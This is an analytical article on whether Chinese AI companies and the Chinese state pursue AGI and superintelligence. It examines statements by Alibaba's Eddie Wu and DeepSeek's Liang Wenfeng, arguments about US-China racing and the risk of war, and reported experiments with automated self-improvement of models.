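# AGI and superintelligence as stated goals of Chinese AI companies

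## The dispute over whether China wants AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The heads of four leading Chinese AI companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) have said publicly that they are trying to build it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has since named superintelligence as the end goal.

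Many China specialists describe the country differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. Kyle Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to speed up manufacturing, health care and research, and that AGI is not their goal. Other specialists disagree. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the US and China are racing to AGI, and its *Wuhan's AI Development* counts China's national government among those with that goal.

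Much of the dispute depends on whether "China" means the Communist Party leadership, the ministries, a few thousand engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou, or all of them. ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It sided with the sceptic on government policy, but then objected that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists".

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary widely. Wu has described it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, uses a stricter definition in its *2024 Report to Congress*: systems that equal or better human capabilities in all cognitive domains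 and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet Wu's definition and fall far short of the Commission's, so a Chinese chief executive and an American commissioner who both say "AGI" may mean systems that would arrive years apart. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous because it can mean "general-purpose AI" as well.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses human intelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could surpass us by as much as we surpass frogs or fieldmice. People who expect ASI soon after AGI usually argue that AI capable of AI research will help build a better successor, which will do that research even better. In its speeches, Alibaba includes this kind of self-improvement in its definition of ASI.

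The technology under discussion is the large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model produces answers, essays and computer code by repeating that prediction. Training and running it takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. One way to measure compute is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a member of the Commission's staff, gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. By this measure, these were the leading Chinese and American models of 2025, and Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max.

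Training a model produces a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model, though the training data and code usually stay private. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, while most of the top American models remain closed and customers pay to use them over the internet.

### The four companies

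Alibaba, the oldest and largest of the four, began in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace and now also runs one of China's main cloud-computing businesses. By Luong's count, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, by March 2026. Alibaba can draw on large revenues. In early 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than all its capital spending from 2015 to 2024.

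Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had founded in 2016, according to Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng* (2026). High-Flyer supplied all of DeepSeek's money in the lab's early years. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that a Chinese lab could get close to the American frontier despite US chip export controls. Liang kept voting control after DeepSeek's funding round of June 2026. WireScreen (2026), a data firm that reads Chinese corporate filings, puts his economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company at 81.6%.

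Moonshot, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models, which are strong at coding and agentic work (planning and using software tools). Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reports that Yang, 33, started the company in 2023 and still owns about 51.8% of its domestic entity. Alibaba was an early backer and invested about $1 billion.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. Its co-founder Tang Jie is a Tsinghua professor. Alibaba, Tencent and several state-led funds have invested in it, and it now raises money on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology. In July 2026 it placed HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion) of new shares and committed to spending the proceeds by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Since January 2025 it has been on the US Commerce Department's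 Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

Although these four companies compete, Alibaba has invested in two of the other three, and Yang studied in Tang's laboratory. Because of these ties, their four statements about AGI are somewhat weaker evidence than four statements from people who had never met.

### Three claims that run together

"China is not racing to AGI" can mean at least three things. The state claim is that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The general claim is that Chinese actors as a whole, including companies, do not think in terms of AGI. The race claim is that no one in China is trying to reach AGI before the United States in the belief that being first is decisive.

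The race claim should include a belief about being first because a race needs a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because a country that falls behind in output can catch up later, and nobody has won. They define an actor as racing if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from wanting to reach AGI faster than others. AGI is a plausible finishing line because it is thought to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to let its owner dominate everyone else.

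The claims are easy to confuse because the general one, if true, would imply the other two. A country in which nobody thinks about AGI can neither make it a priority nor hurry towards it. Writers often make the mistake of reasoning in the other direction, from a narrower claim to the general one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke offer evidence mostly about the government: the top leaders have set no AGI target, influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and there is no sign of a huge state project. This supports the state claim well, but their conclusion is about "China", and a reader could easily infer that the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have no interest in AGI.

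A hypothetical example helps separate the claims. Suppose a Ms Lin runs an AI company in Chengdu. She means what she says about AGI, and she spends nearly all her investors' money on a system meant to do any desk job as well as a capable graduate. She publishes the model's weights. She will be annoyed if a Californian laboratory builds such a system a year before she does, but she expects several companies to sell them eventually, as several companies sell aircraft. Her grant from the provincial government is for software that allocates hospital beds.

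Ms Lin's example is enough to disprove the general claim. It does not disprove the state claim, because the officials who fund her want better-run hospitals and would want them even if she had never heard of AGI. Nor does it disprove the race claim, since she does not think that coming first decides anything. Evidence against the state claim would have to come from the leadership, such as a plan that sets human-level AI as a target and commits serious money to it. The race claim would be false if someone in Ms Lin's position told her staff that whoever reaches AGI first will rule the rest, and was hurrying for that reason.

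A looser version of the general claim is that most of China's AI industry does not think in terms of AGI, though a few people do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes roughly this position. It says that AGI as a turning point in history is "less discussed" among Chinese companies, and it treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. That may well be right as a count of who holds which view, but Liang and Wu run DeepSeek and Alibaba, and such a count is a poor guide to an industry in which a handful of companies build the best models.

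### What depends on the answer

In its November 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with a "DX" defence-procurement rating that would move those companies' orders to the front of suppliers' queues. All twelve members voted for the report.

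The AI findings in the USCC summary describe China's development of AI for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making, but they do not list AGI as a Chinese aim. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, defended it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) by saying that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He added that the United States should assume that China's progress will surprise it, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China is ahead. This has some force as an argument for precaution, but it relies on an assumption about China and uses little evidence of Chinese intentions.

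The Commission's output has since changed slightly. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the top recommendation in the Commission's 2025 report was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, with a classified recommendation on the race in AI and other technologies ranked below it. In March 2026, Luong described a Chinese strategy built on open models and rapid deployment, but left open whether China prefers that approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

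The assumption that a rival has the same aim is common well beyond the Commission. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how American AI companies invoke Chinese AGI when they ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the case for it, including that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They write that the urgency disappears if China has no plan to build AGI rapidly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point about an American superintelligence project.

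A determined advocate of racing might want the United States to race even if China is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the advocate's reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in which only the order of the payoffs matters. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under these payoffs, a country does better by racing whether its rival races (2 beats 0) or holds back (4 beats 3). The evidence about China then changes only the motive for racing. The United States would be protecting itself from domination if China were racing, but pursuing dominance for its own sake if China were not, which would be much harder to ask Congress to fund. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs because they leave out dangers that racing brings.

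War is one of those dangers, and how likely it seems also depends a good deal on what one assumes about China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the path to AGI as a contest between two main players, the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains a mechanism that long predates AI, in which a great power that thinks its rival is about to gain overwhelming strength may strike before that happens.

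To strike first, China's leaders would need to believe that AGI is close and that an American lead in it would be permanent, but they would not need an AGI programme of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explicitly assumes that China "will wake up" and respond to American progress, possibly with a threat of war. If the state claim holds because Beijing doubts that AGI is near, this route to war is less likely for now than such scenarios imply. It could become more likely without any Chinese company changing its plans. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warn that an American sprint to win such a race might provoke China to join it.

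The companies' aims matter more than the government's to the risk of an American first strike. Officials in Washington who believed that DeepSeek or Alibaba was about to build superintelligence would have reason to be afraid even if the Chinese government had never asked for it.

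## What Alibaba's leaders have said

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese) told investors on an earnings call on 20 February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective. He cited the size of the market. He defined AGI as AI that could do at least 80% of what people can do, and wages make up about half of the world's output. AGI could therefore substitute for most paid work, and selling it could become the largest industry in the world.

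Taken literally, the two figures imply a market of about 40% of world output, or more than $40 trillion a year. AI companies would earn far less than that, with most of the gain going to their customers. Wages are high because capable people are scarce, and once several companies can supply the same work by adding chips, competition will push its price down towards the cost of hardware and electricity. Even a small share would be enough for Wu's case, since 1% of the total would be roughly three times Alibaba's annual revenue at the time.

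At the 2024 Apsara Conference, Alibaba's yearly cloud-computing event in Hangzhou, Wu said that AI would take over the digital world. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) treats this claim as a forerunner of the superintelligence vision presented the following year.

### The three stages

Wu set out a path to superintelligence at the following year's conference, on 24 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full speech in English. Wu described AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said that its arrival now appeared inevitable. He called it only a beginning, with ASI to follow. He said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI would solve problems that people have so far been unable to solve in medicine, materials, energy and interstellar travel.

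Since February, the 80% figure had changed from a share of human capabilities to a share of routine work, which is an easier standard. Software could handle most of a hospital's form-filling, for example, and still be unable to do most of what its doctors do.

Wu based his claim that AGI is inevitable on the pace of progress and the scale of investment. He said that in three years AI had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD, and that it had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Token use was doubling every two or three months. Investors had put more than $400 billion into AI worldwide in the past year, and he expected more than $4 trillion over the next five. These trends are good evidence that AI will keep improving for a while, but Wu was extrapolating from them when he called AGI inevitable.

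Wu called the first of his three stages the emergence of intelligence. Its defining feature is that AI learns from people. The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on that text learned to hold a conversation, work out what someone wants and reason through several steps.

Wu said that in 2025 the world had reached the second stage, autonomous action, in which AI assists people. A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into tasks and carries them out with software or physical devices. AI gets from the first stage to this one by learning to use tools and write code. Wu compared tool use to the role of tools in human evolution. Coding lets an agent make tools it needs but lacks. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI and said that agents able to code on their own could in theory solve infinitely complex problems.

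This is the best-supported step in the speech, since companies were already selling agents that used tools and wrote code. The remark about infinitely complex problems is a much stronger claim. Someone who can write any program still has to work out which one would solve the problem, and in research that is often the hard part.

The second stage is meant to lead to the third as the use of agents spreads. Agents in factories, shops and laboratories would connect AI to most of what happens in the world and to the data it produces. That would make possible the third stage, which Wu called self-iteration, when AI surpasses people. This stage has two requirements.

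Wu said that AI first needs raw data from the physical world. In his view, it had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created those fields and recorded them in text, so a model trained on text has the original material. In most other fields, it has only people's summaries. He gave the example of a car company head who plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. An AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles, he said, could design a far better car than that process would. He compared this to the change in self-driving cars, where engineers moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn directly from sensor readings.

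The car example is weaker than it sounds. Data from vehicles would show how people drive and which parts wear out, but not what buyers will want next year, which the head of the company also has to guess. The comparison with self-driving has a similar weakness, because many of those systems still learn from people, through recordings of human drivers. Wu's account of raw data also weakens his own case that AGI is inevitable, because the olympiad medals came from mathematics, one of the few fields he had just described as unusually well suited to AI.

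The other requirement is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own architectures. They would also keep learning after release, with each interaction adjusting their parameters. Wu said that after countless rounds of this, an early form of ASI would appear, and technological progress would then speed up beyond anything we can imagine.

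This part of the speech makes the strongest claims with the least support. A loop of this kind keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If the first round adds 10 points to a model's score on a test and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never pass 20 points. Wu gave no reason to expect improvements to become easier to find. He also assumed that feedback from the world would be reliable enough to learn from. Proofs and programs can be checked, but a customer may be happy with bad advice.

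### What the speech was selling

Wu spent much of the speech on Alibaba's products. His first "judgment" was that large models would replace today's operating systems. He said people would describe what they wanted in ordinary language and an agent would build it, making most commercial software unnecessary. He said Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen models because it wanted them to be the "Android" of this period.

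Wu's second judgment was that a "super AI cloud" would be the next computer. Each person might have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, all of which would need data centres. He said tokens would be the electricity of the future. He forecast that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide could meet the demand, and he clearly expected Alibaba's to be one of them. He promised to add to the company's existing investment plan, and Alibaba's shares jumped that day.

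Together, the two judgments form a business plan. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba can likewise give away a model and charge for the computing that runs it, and each of Wu's three stages would need more computing than the last. A sceptic could fairly conclude that Wu's account of the road to ASI was meant to promote Alibaba's cloud business.

A commercial motive would explain Wu's enthusiasm for AI better than his choice of superintelligence as the goal. Agents that write code and handle paperwork are enough reason for customers to rent more servers, and Wu could have made the same pitch without mentioning superintelligence, roughly as most heads of large Chinese companies had been doing. A commercial motive is also compatible with a sincere one. As his argument from wages in February showed, a company that expects AGI to create the world's largest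 industry has good reason to want to build it.

Wu said nothing about danger from ASI. He asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own, and answered that "we are optimistic about the future". He described agents working day and night in homes and factories, and said each person might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors. The closest he came to naming a risk was to say that using models over the internet, as is usual today, does not protect privacy well enough. The omission is striking in a speech about machines that redesign themselves until they surpass us. Wu may see little danger, or he may only have thought a sales conference was the wrong place to discuss it.

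He also did not mention the United States. He spoke of supporting developers worldwide and never said that China must reach ASI before anyone else, or that whoever gets there first will shut out the rest. He instead forecast that five or six platforms would survive, which leaves room for several winners. The speech is strong evidence against the general claim that Chinese companies do not think in terms of AGI, but it gives almost no support to the idea of a race with America.

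### Afra Wang's reading

On the day of the speech, Afra Wang (2025) wrote in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* that it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. ChinaTalk later ran the essay as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025). Wang, who writes about technology in China and Silicon Valley, had previously described a "faith gap" over AGI. By her account, people in Chinese technology used the term constantly but did not believe in it. They saw technology as a tool, and the heads of big companies preferred phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries" and "inclusive AI".

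Wu, one of Alibaba's 18 founders, was an unlikely person to change this, because he is known as technically minded and reserved and seldom spoke in public. Wang traces the industry's caution to the regulatory crackdown that followed a 2020 speech by Jack Ma, another Alibaba founder, after which large companies stopped offering grand visions of the future. Wang thinks DeepSeek's success later restored their confidence.

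Wang also had reservations. Wu's language borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley and was hard to reconcile with what Wang had seen during five weeks in China that August and September. One company was selling a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other air conditioner. In Shanghai, a "smart mirror" told visitors whether they had applied sunscreen evenly. A professor at an institute in the city's enormous, half-empty "AI Town" dismissed it as a real estate project.

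Wang argues persuasively that Alibaba changed how it talked about AI. Liang Wenfeng had already spoken of AGI, but DeepSeek was a small laboratory with little to sell. Alibaba is a large listed company with customers, regulators and shareholders, and Wu had gone beyond AGI to name superintelligence. A keynote is weaker evidence of what people in the industry believe. The air conditioner and the mirror show that many Chinese businesses use "AI" as a label, but reveal little about the beliefs of the engineers who train Qwen.

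### Wuzhen, November 2025

Six weeks later, on 7 November 2025, Wu gave a more restrained version of the same talk at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. According to the edited transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025), he began with AI Plus, the government's programme for using AI across the economy, and said he was confident that China could meet its goals for 2035.

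Wu kept the three stages, with some changes. He now described the second as the transition towards AGI and said that it had only just begun. The third was still ASI, but he said it "remains far in the future". In September he had said that the path to ASI was becoming clearer, but he had given no date, so the two statements do not contradict each other. According to the article's introduction, Wu called AGI "a present reality", but the transcript, which is the better source for quotations, does not support that.

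He also devoted a good part of the speech to "technological inclusivity", which he called central to Alibaba's values, and to what AI could do for old people, children and people with disabilities. This is very close to the "inclusive AI" that Wang had listed among the stock phrases of cautious executives. Wu still included superintelligence in the speech, and it seems more likely that he was adapting to his audience than that he had grown more doubtful about ASI in six weeks. He had been addressing developers and customers in Hangzhou, but was a guest of the state in Wuzhen.

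### Machine intelligence, September 2026

Opening the next Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026, Wu said that "machine intelligence" was turning thought into a commodity, as the Industrial Revolution had done with physical power. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his forecast that machines would eventually do 99.9% of all thinking, which he said was the share of physical work they already did.

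The other numbers in the speech follow from that one. If machines do 99.9% of the thinking, they do about 1,000 times as much as people. Wu put today's total at less than 3% of human thinking, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, a report by 李 (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Growing from 3% to 1,000 times the human total is an increase of about 33,000-fold, hence Wu's claim that the market could still grow by tens of thousands of times. The whole calculation is based on an analogy with engines. Wu doesn't say in either report how he measures an amount of thinking.

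Machines could also do 1,000 times as much thinking as people without being more intelligent, by running billions of mediocre agents. Wu clearly expected more capable AI than that, since he predicted that top-level thinking would stop being a luxury and that every specialised field could have millions of AI scientists and experts. But he had moved the emphasis from how intelligent AI would become to how much of it Alibaba could supply. This fits poorly with his 2025 argument from wages. Commodities usually sell for little more than they cost to make, so if thinking becomes a commodity, today's wages are a poor guide to what its suppliers will be paid.

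Wu added that the defining products of this period had yet to appear, and he compared AI coding to the first electric lights. Alibaba intends to supply the models, chips and cloud services behind those products, whoever invents them, and plans more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), in a Beijing business newspaper, compares Wu's 2025 message, that AI would go beyond AGI to ASI, with his 2026 message, that intelligence was becoming a commodity produced at scale. Yicai Global's report of the 2026 speech mentions neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", but this does not mean that Alibaba had dropped the goal. According to 李, Wu said that the path to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds training data and judges the results. This is a paraphrase, so Wu may not have used the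 word "superintelligence" on stage. 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026), a post on NetEase's self-publishing platform, also reports Wu saying that Alibaba was exploring this method.

Liu Dayiheng gave the details. Alibaba had announced his appointment as head of the Qwen language-model project the night before the conference, about six months after Lin Junyang left, according to 叶 (2026) in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. According to another NetEase post, 网易's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), Liu said Alibaba had already tried the method on Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model. The model read test logs and user feedback to find its weaknesses, then produced training data to correct them and designed experiments to test the data. Data that worked on a small model went into training the large one. The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds.

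李 writes that people took no part in the self-improvement loop. Over this period the model's score on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba was using other training techniques at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the loop.

Liu gave two more examples. Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to an Alibaba chip that was new to it, and increased the work each running copy of the smaller model could do by 96%. It also spent more than 60 hours designing a chip component from a written specification, and cut the component's area by 42% with no loss of performance. Gains like these matter for self-improvement because cheaper computing lets a company run more experiments.

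This is a partial start on the third stage Wu described in his 2025 speech. The model improved its own training data, which Wu had listed as one element of self-learning. He had also listed upgrades to the model's architecture, but Liu's examples include none. The loop ran on logs and comments from users rather than raw data from the physical world, which Wu had named as the other requirement for surpassing people. Thirty-three rounds are too few to tell whether that requirement matters less than Wu thought or the loop will eventually run short of useful material.

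浙江日报, the Communist Party's newspaper for Zhejiang province, covered the announcement in *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026). The article said that AI was now training itself and that this opened up new possibilities for exploring superintelligence.

Alibaba also plans much larger models than Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the company intends to train one with 5 to 10 trillion. 北京商报 adds that Qwen4 was already in training and that the larger sizes were for the later Qwen4.5 and Qwen5. 李 quotes the purpose of these later versions as handling longer and more complex tasks and advancing "towards ASI", but doesn't identify who at Alibaba said this. The company was therefore still using the term a year after Wu introduced it, at least to describe the purpose of its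 next models.

Wu spoke the day before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit and a meeting with Donald Trump. According to ABC News, American AI executives were calling for a slowdown and warning that China's progress threatened the United States. Neither Yicai Global nor 李 reports that Wu responded to them or discussed the dangers of self-improving AI.

On an earnings call on 19 November 2026, Wu said that AI was still at an early stage. This time he justified building strong models as a way to keep customers. He argued that an application without a distinctive, stronger model behind it would struggle to hold on to its users, because competitors could build the same thing on the same model. This argument does not depend on pursuing AGI. He also expected computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*. Alibaba's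 best chips would go first to training large models, with its own models taking priority over those of its partners.

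## What DeepSeek's founder has said

Liang Wenfeng began talking about AGI almost two years before Eddie Wu did. He rarely speaks in public. By January 2025 he had given only two media interviews, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity. Both were with Waves, a Chinese business outlet. There is also an unofficial transcript of a meeting he held with investors in May 2026, which Liang has not confirmed.

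### Why a hedge fund took up AGI

于 (2023) began the first Waves interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, by asking Liang why a quantitative fund wanted to build large language models. Liang said many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI and had tried other fields before succeeding in finance. He added that AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next, so for them it was "a question of how, not why".

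Later in the interview, Liang gave a more specific reason for pursuing AGI than its difficulty. He was curious about a conjecture that human intelligence may essentially be language, and that what feels like thinking may be weaving words together in one's head. If so, a model trained on text could develop into human-like AGI. To find out, DeepSeek would have to do more than copy GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Liang thought a team could copy existing work cheaply, in a few training runs, using published papers and open code, but that research would take many more experiments, and therefore more chips and better people.

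Liang also said that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, because basic research has such a low return on investment. He compared High-Flyer's chips to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. Yu asked about the suspicion that the fund was promoting AI to draw attention to its other business. Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. The timing also supports him, since High-Flyer had 1,000 graphics processors in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT made such purchases fashionable.

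### "Our destination is AGI"

By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had released V2, a model so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut their own prices in response. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* has the interview in English. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had designed its own architecture when most Chinese companies were copying that of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang's remark about AGI as the destination was part of his answer.

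Liang said that copying Llama made sense for a company that wanted to release an application quickly. He said DeepSeek wanted AGI, so it had to build stronger and eventually larger models with limited resources, which required getting more out of each chip. V2 had a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it, which needed only 5–13% as much memory as the usual design. The savings also let DeepSeek undercut its competitors, so they don't prove that AGI was the motive, but copying would have been safer for a company interested only in applications.

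Liang said AGI could take two, five or ten years, but that it would happen in our lifetimes. He said there was no agreed roadmap even inside DeepSeek, which had bet on three areas: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and other media as well as text). He liked mathematics and code because, like the game of Go, they are closed systems in which a computer can check the answers, so a model can teach itself to a high level. He said AGI might also require contact with the real human world.

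Liang expected a few specialised companies to supply the underlying models while others built products on them, and he wanted DeepSeek to concentrate on the models. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it published everything. Liang thought that keeping a model closed gave only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned to innovate, and publishing helped attract such people because researchers are proud when others build on their work. This reasoning suited a lab that did not yet need revenue from its models to fund its research, since High-Flyer was funding it.

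National pride also motivated Liang. He said that Chinese companies had spent 30 years making money from other people's inventions, and that China should now contribute instead of "freeriding". He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited. He credited generations of Western engineers with the technology and wanted Chinese engineers to join them. He did not argue that China had to reach AGI first.

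### The meeting with investors

DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in 2026, and Liang spoke to prospective investors online that May. A source cited in Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* said Liang repeatedly told the investors he was committed to AGI. He said DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding* relays a Bloomberg report that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profits and planned to keep releasing open models.

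These accounts came out before a supposed transcript of the meeting began to circulate in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published it with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that an AI had tidied it without marking who was speaking, and that Huxiu had not checked it against a recording. Bloomberg could not vouch for it either, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. His reaction suggests that the transcript comes from a real meeting, though it doesn't confirm any particular sentence.

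The text certainly contains mistakes. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated part of it, including an investor's question about how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and catching up to the "MILES/office level" in coding. The newsletter identifies "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but it would be odd to ask about catching up with software DeepSeek already has. The investor more likely said "Mythos" and "Opus", the names of two Anthropic models.

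Reports from before the leak establish that Liang told investors that he was pursuing AGI, that research came before quick profits and that DeepSeek would keep its models open. The transcript is the only source for the route to AGI described below, the figures for the gap with the United States and the pricing details.

### The route to AGI

In the transcript, Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase, with each step building on the ones before. Language models came first, followed by chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The current step is agents. He expects continual learning next, then AI that develops its own successors, and finally embodied AI, meaning robots.

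Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its initial training and to retain what it learns. Today's models mostly lack it. Their weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so they can use new information only while it is in their context, the text they are processing.

Liang gives the example of a new employee who takes two months to get to know a company. After that, a manager can say "ask Wang to come over" and the employee will know who Wang is and where to find him. An AI agent needs all this explained. Liang thinks AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and all the relevant context, but nobody can write down everything an experienced employee knows. He says an AI that could spend two months learning the job could replace the employee.

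This describes a real weakness well, but it may not be the only important one. A capable new employee also works out which of the many things they hear in those two months matter. When an investor asked whether taste and intuition would still count once AI could improve itself, Liang replied that AI had plenty of both and pointed to the essays it writes. But a decent essay is fairly weak evidence that a model can choose a good research problem.

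He also admits that nobody has found a method of continual learning that really works. DeepSeek has many promising ideas, but none has worked yet. He calls this kind of research a lucky dip, because trying an idea takes few chips and anyone at the company can try one. His roadmap is quite specific about the order of the steps, but the next one, continual learning, is still unsolved. When asked in the meeting how long AGI would take, he gave no date and said only that AGI would at least have to be able to learn continually.

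Liang says that continual learning would lead to recursive improvement, whereas the investor who asked about it treated the two as the same thing. In his account, a model that could keep learning would be able to do everything people do, including the research needed to build a better model. He says that DeepSeek already builds each model to be useful to its own staff first, because a model that speeds up the company's research will bring the next one sooner. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. For now, he says, the AI works only alongside people. By Alibaba's account, the self-improvement loop it described four months later was more automated.

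Liang says that this process is non-linear but has no critical point. For example, if a new model took 12 months to develop and each model cut the time needed for the next by a fifth, the following three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. Development would soon be twice as fast, but no single release would mark the arrival of AGI. Liang calls the stage at which AI builds its own successors the "singularity", but expects it to be gradual and possibly long.

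A shortage of chips could slow this down. A model can help DeepSeek's researchers write code and think of experiments, but they still need chips to run the experiments, and Liang says DeepSeek lacks chips more than anything else. If AI begins to speed up its own development, companies with more compute may benefit more.

Liang puts robots last because he would like AI to do most of the work of developing them. He says building them first would be exhausting and take a great deal of data and labour. In The Low Down's translation, he makes the same complaint about building "general intelligence" by hand, and says it will be easy once AI can learn continually. The software probably mistranscribed "embodied" as "general", since AGI is the goal of the whole plan. He sees robots as DeepSeek's likely end point because people need food, clothing and shelter, and software alone can't do the physical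 work of providing them.

Wu said that AI would need raw data from the physical world before it could surpass people, whereas Liang expects AI to become capable of all human work first and then help build the robots. Liang has also become more definite since 2024, when he thought that AGI might require multimodality and contact with the real world. In the transcript, he treats multimodality as a useful component but not part of the main route. He considers video generation and world models, which simulate physical surroundings, irrelevant to making AI more intelligent at this stage.

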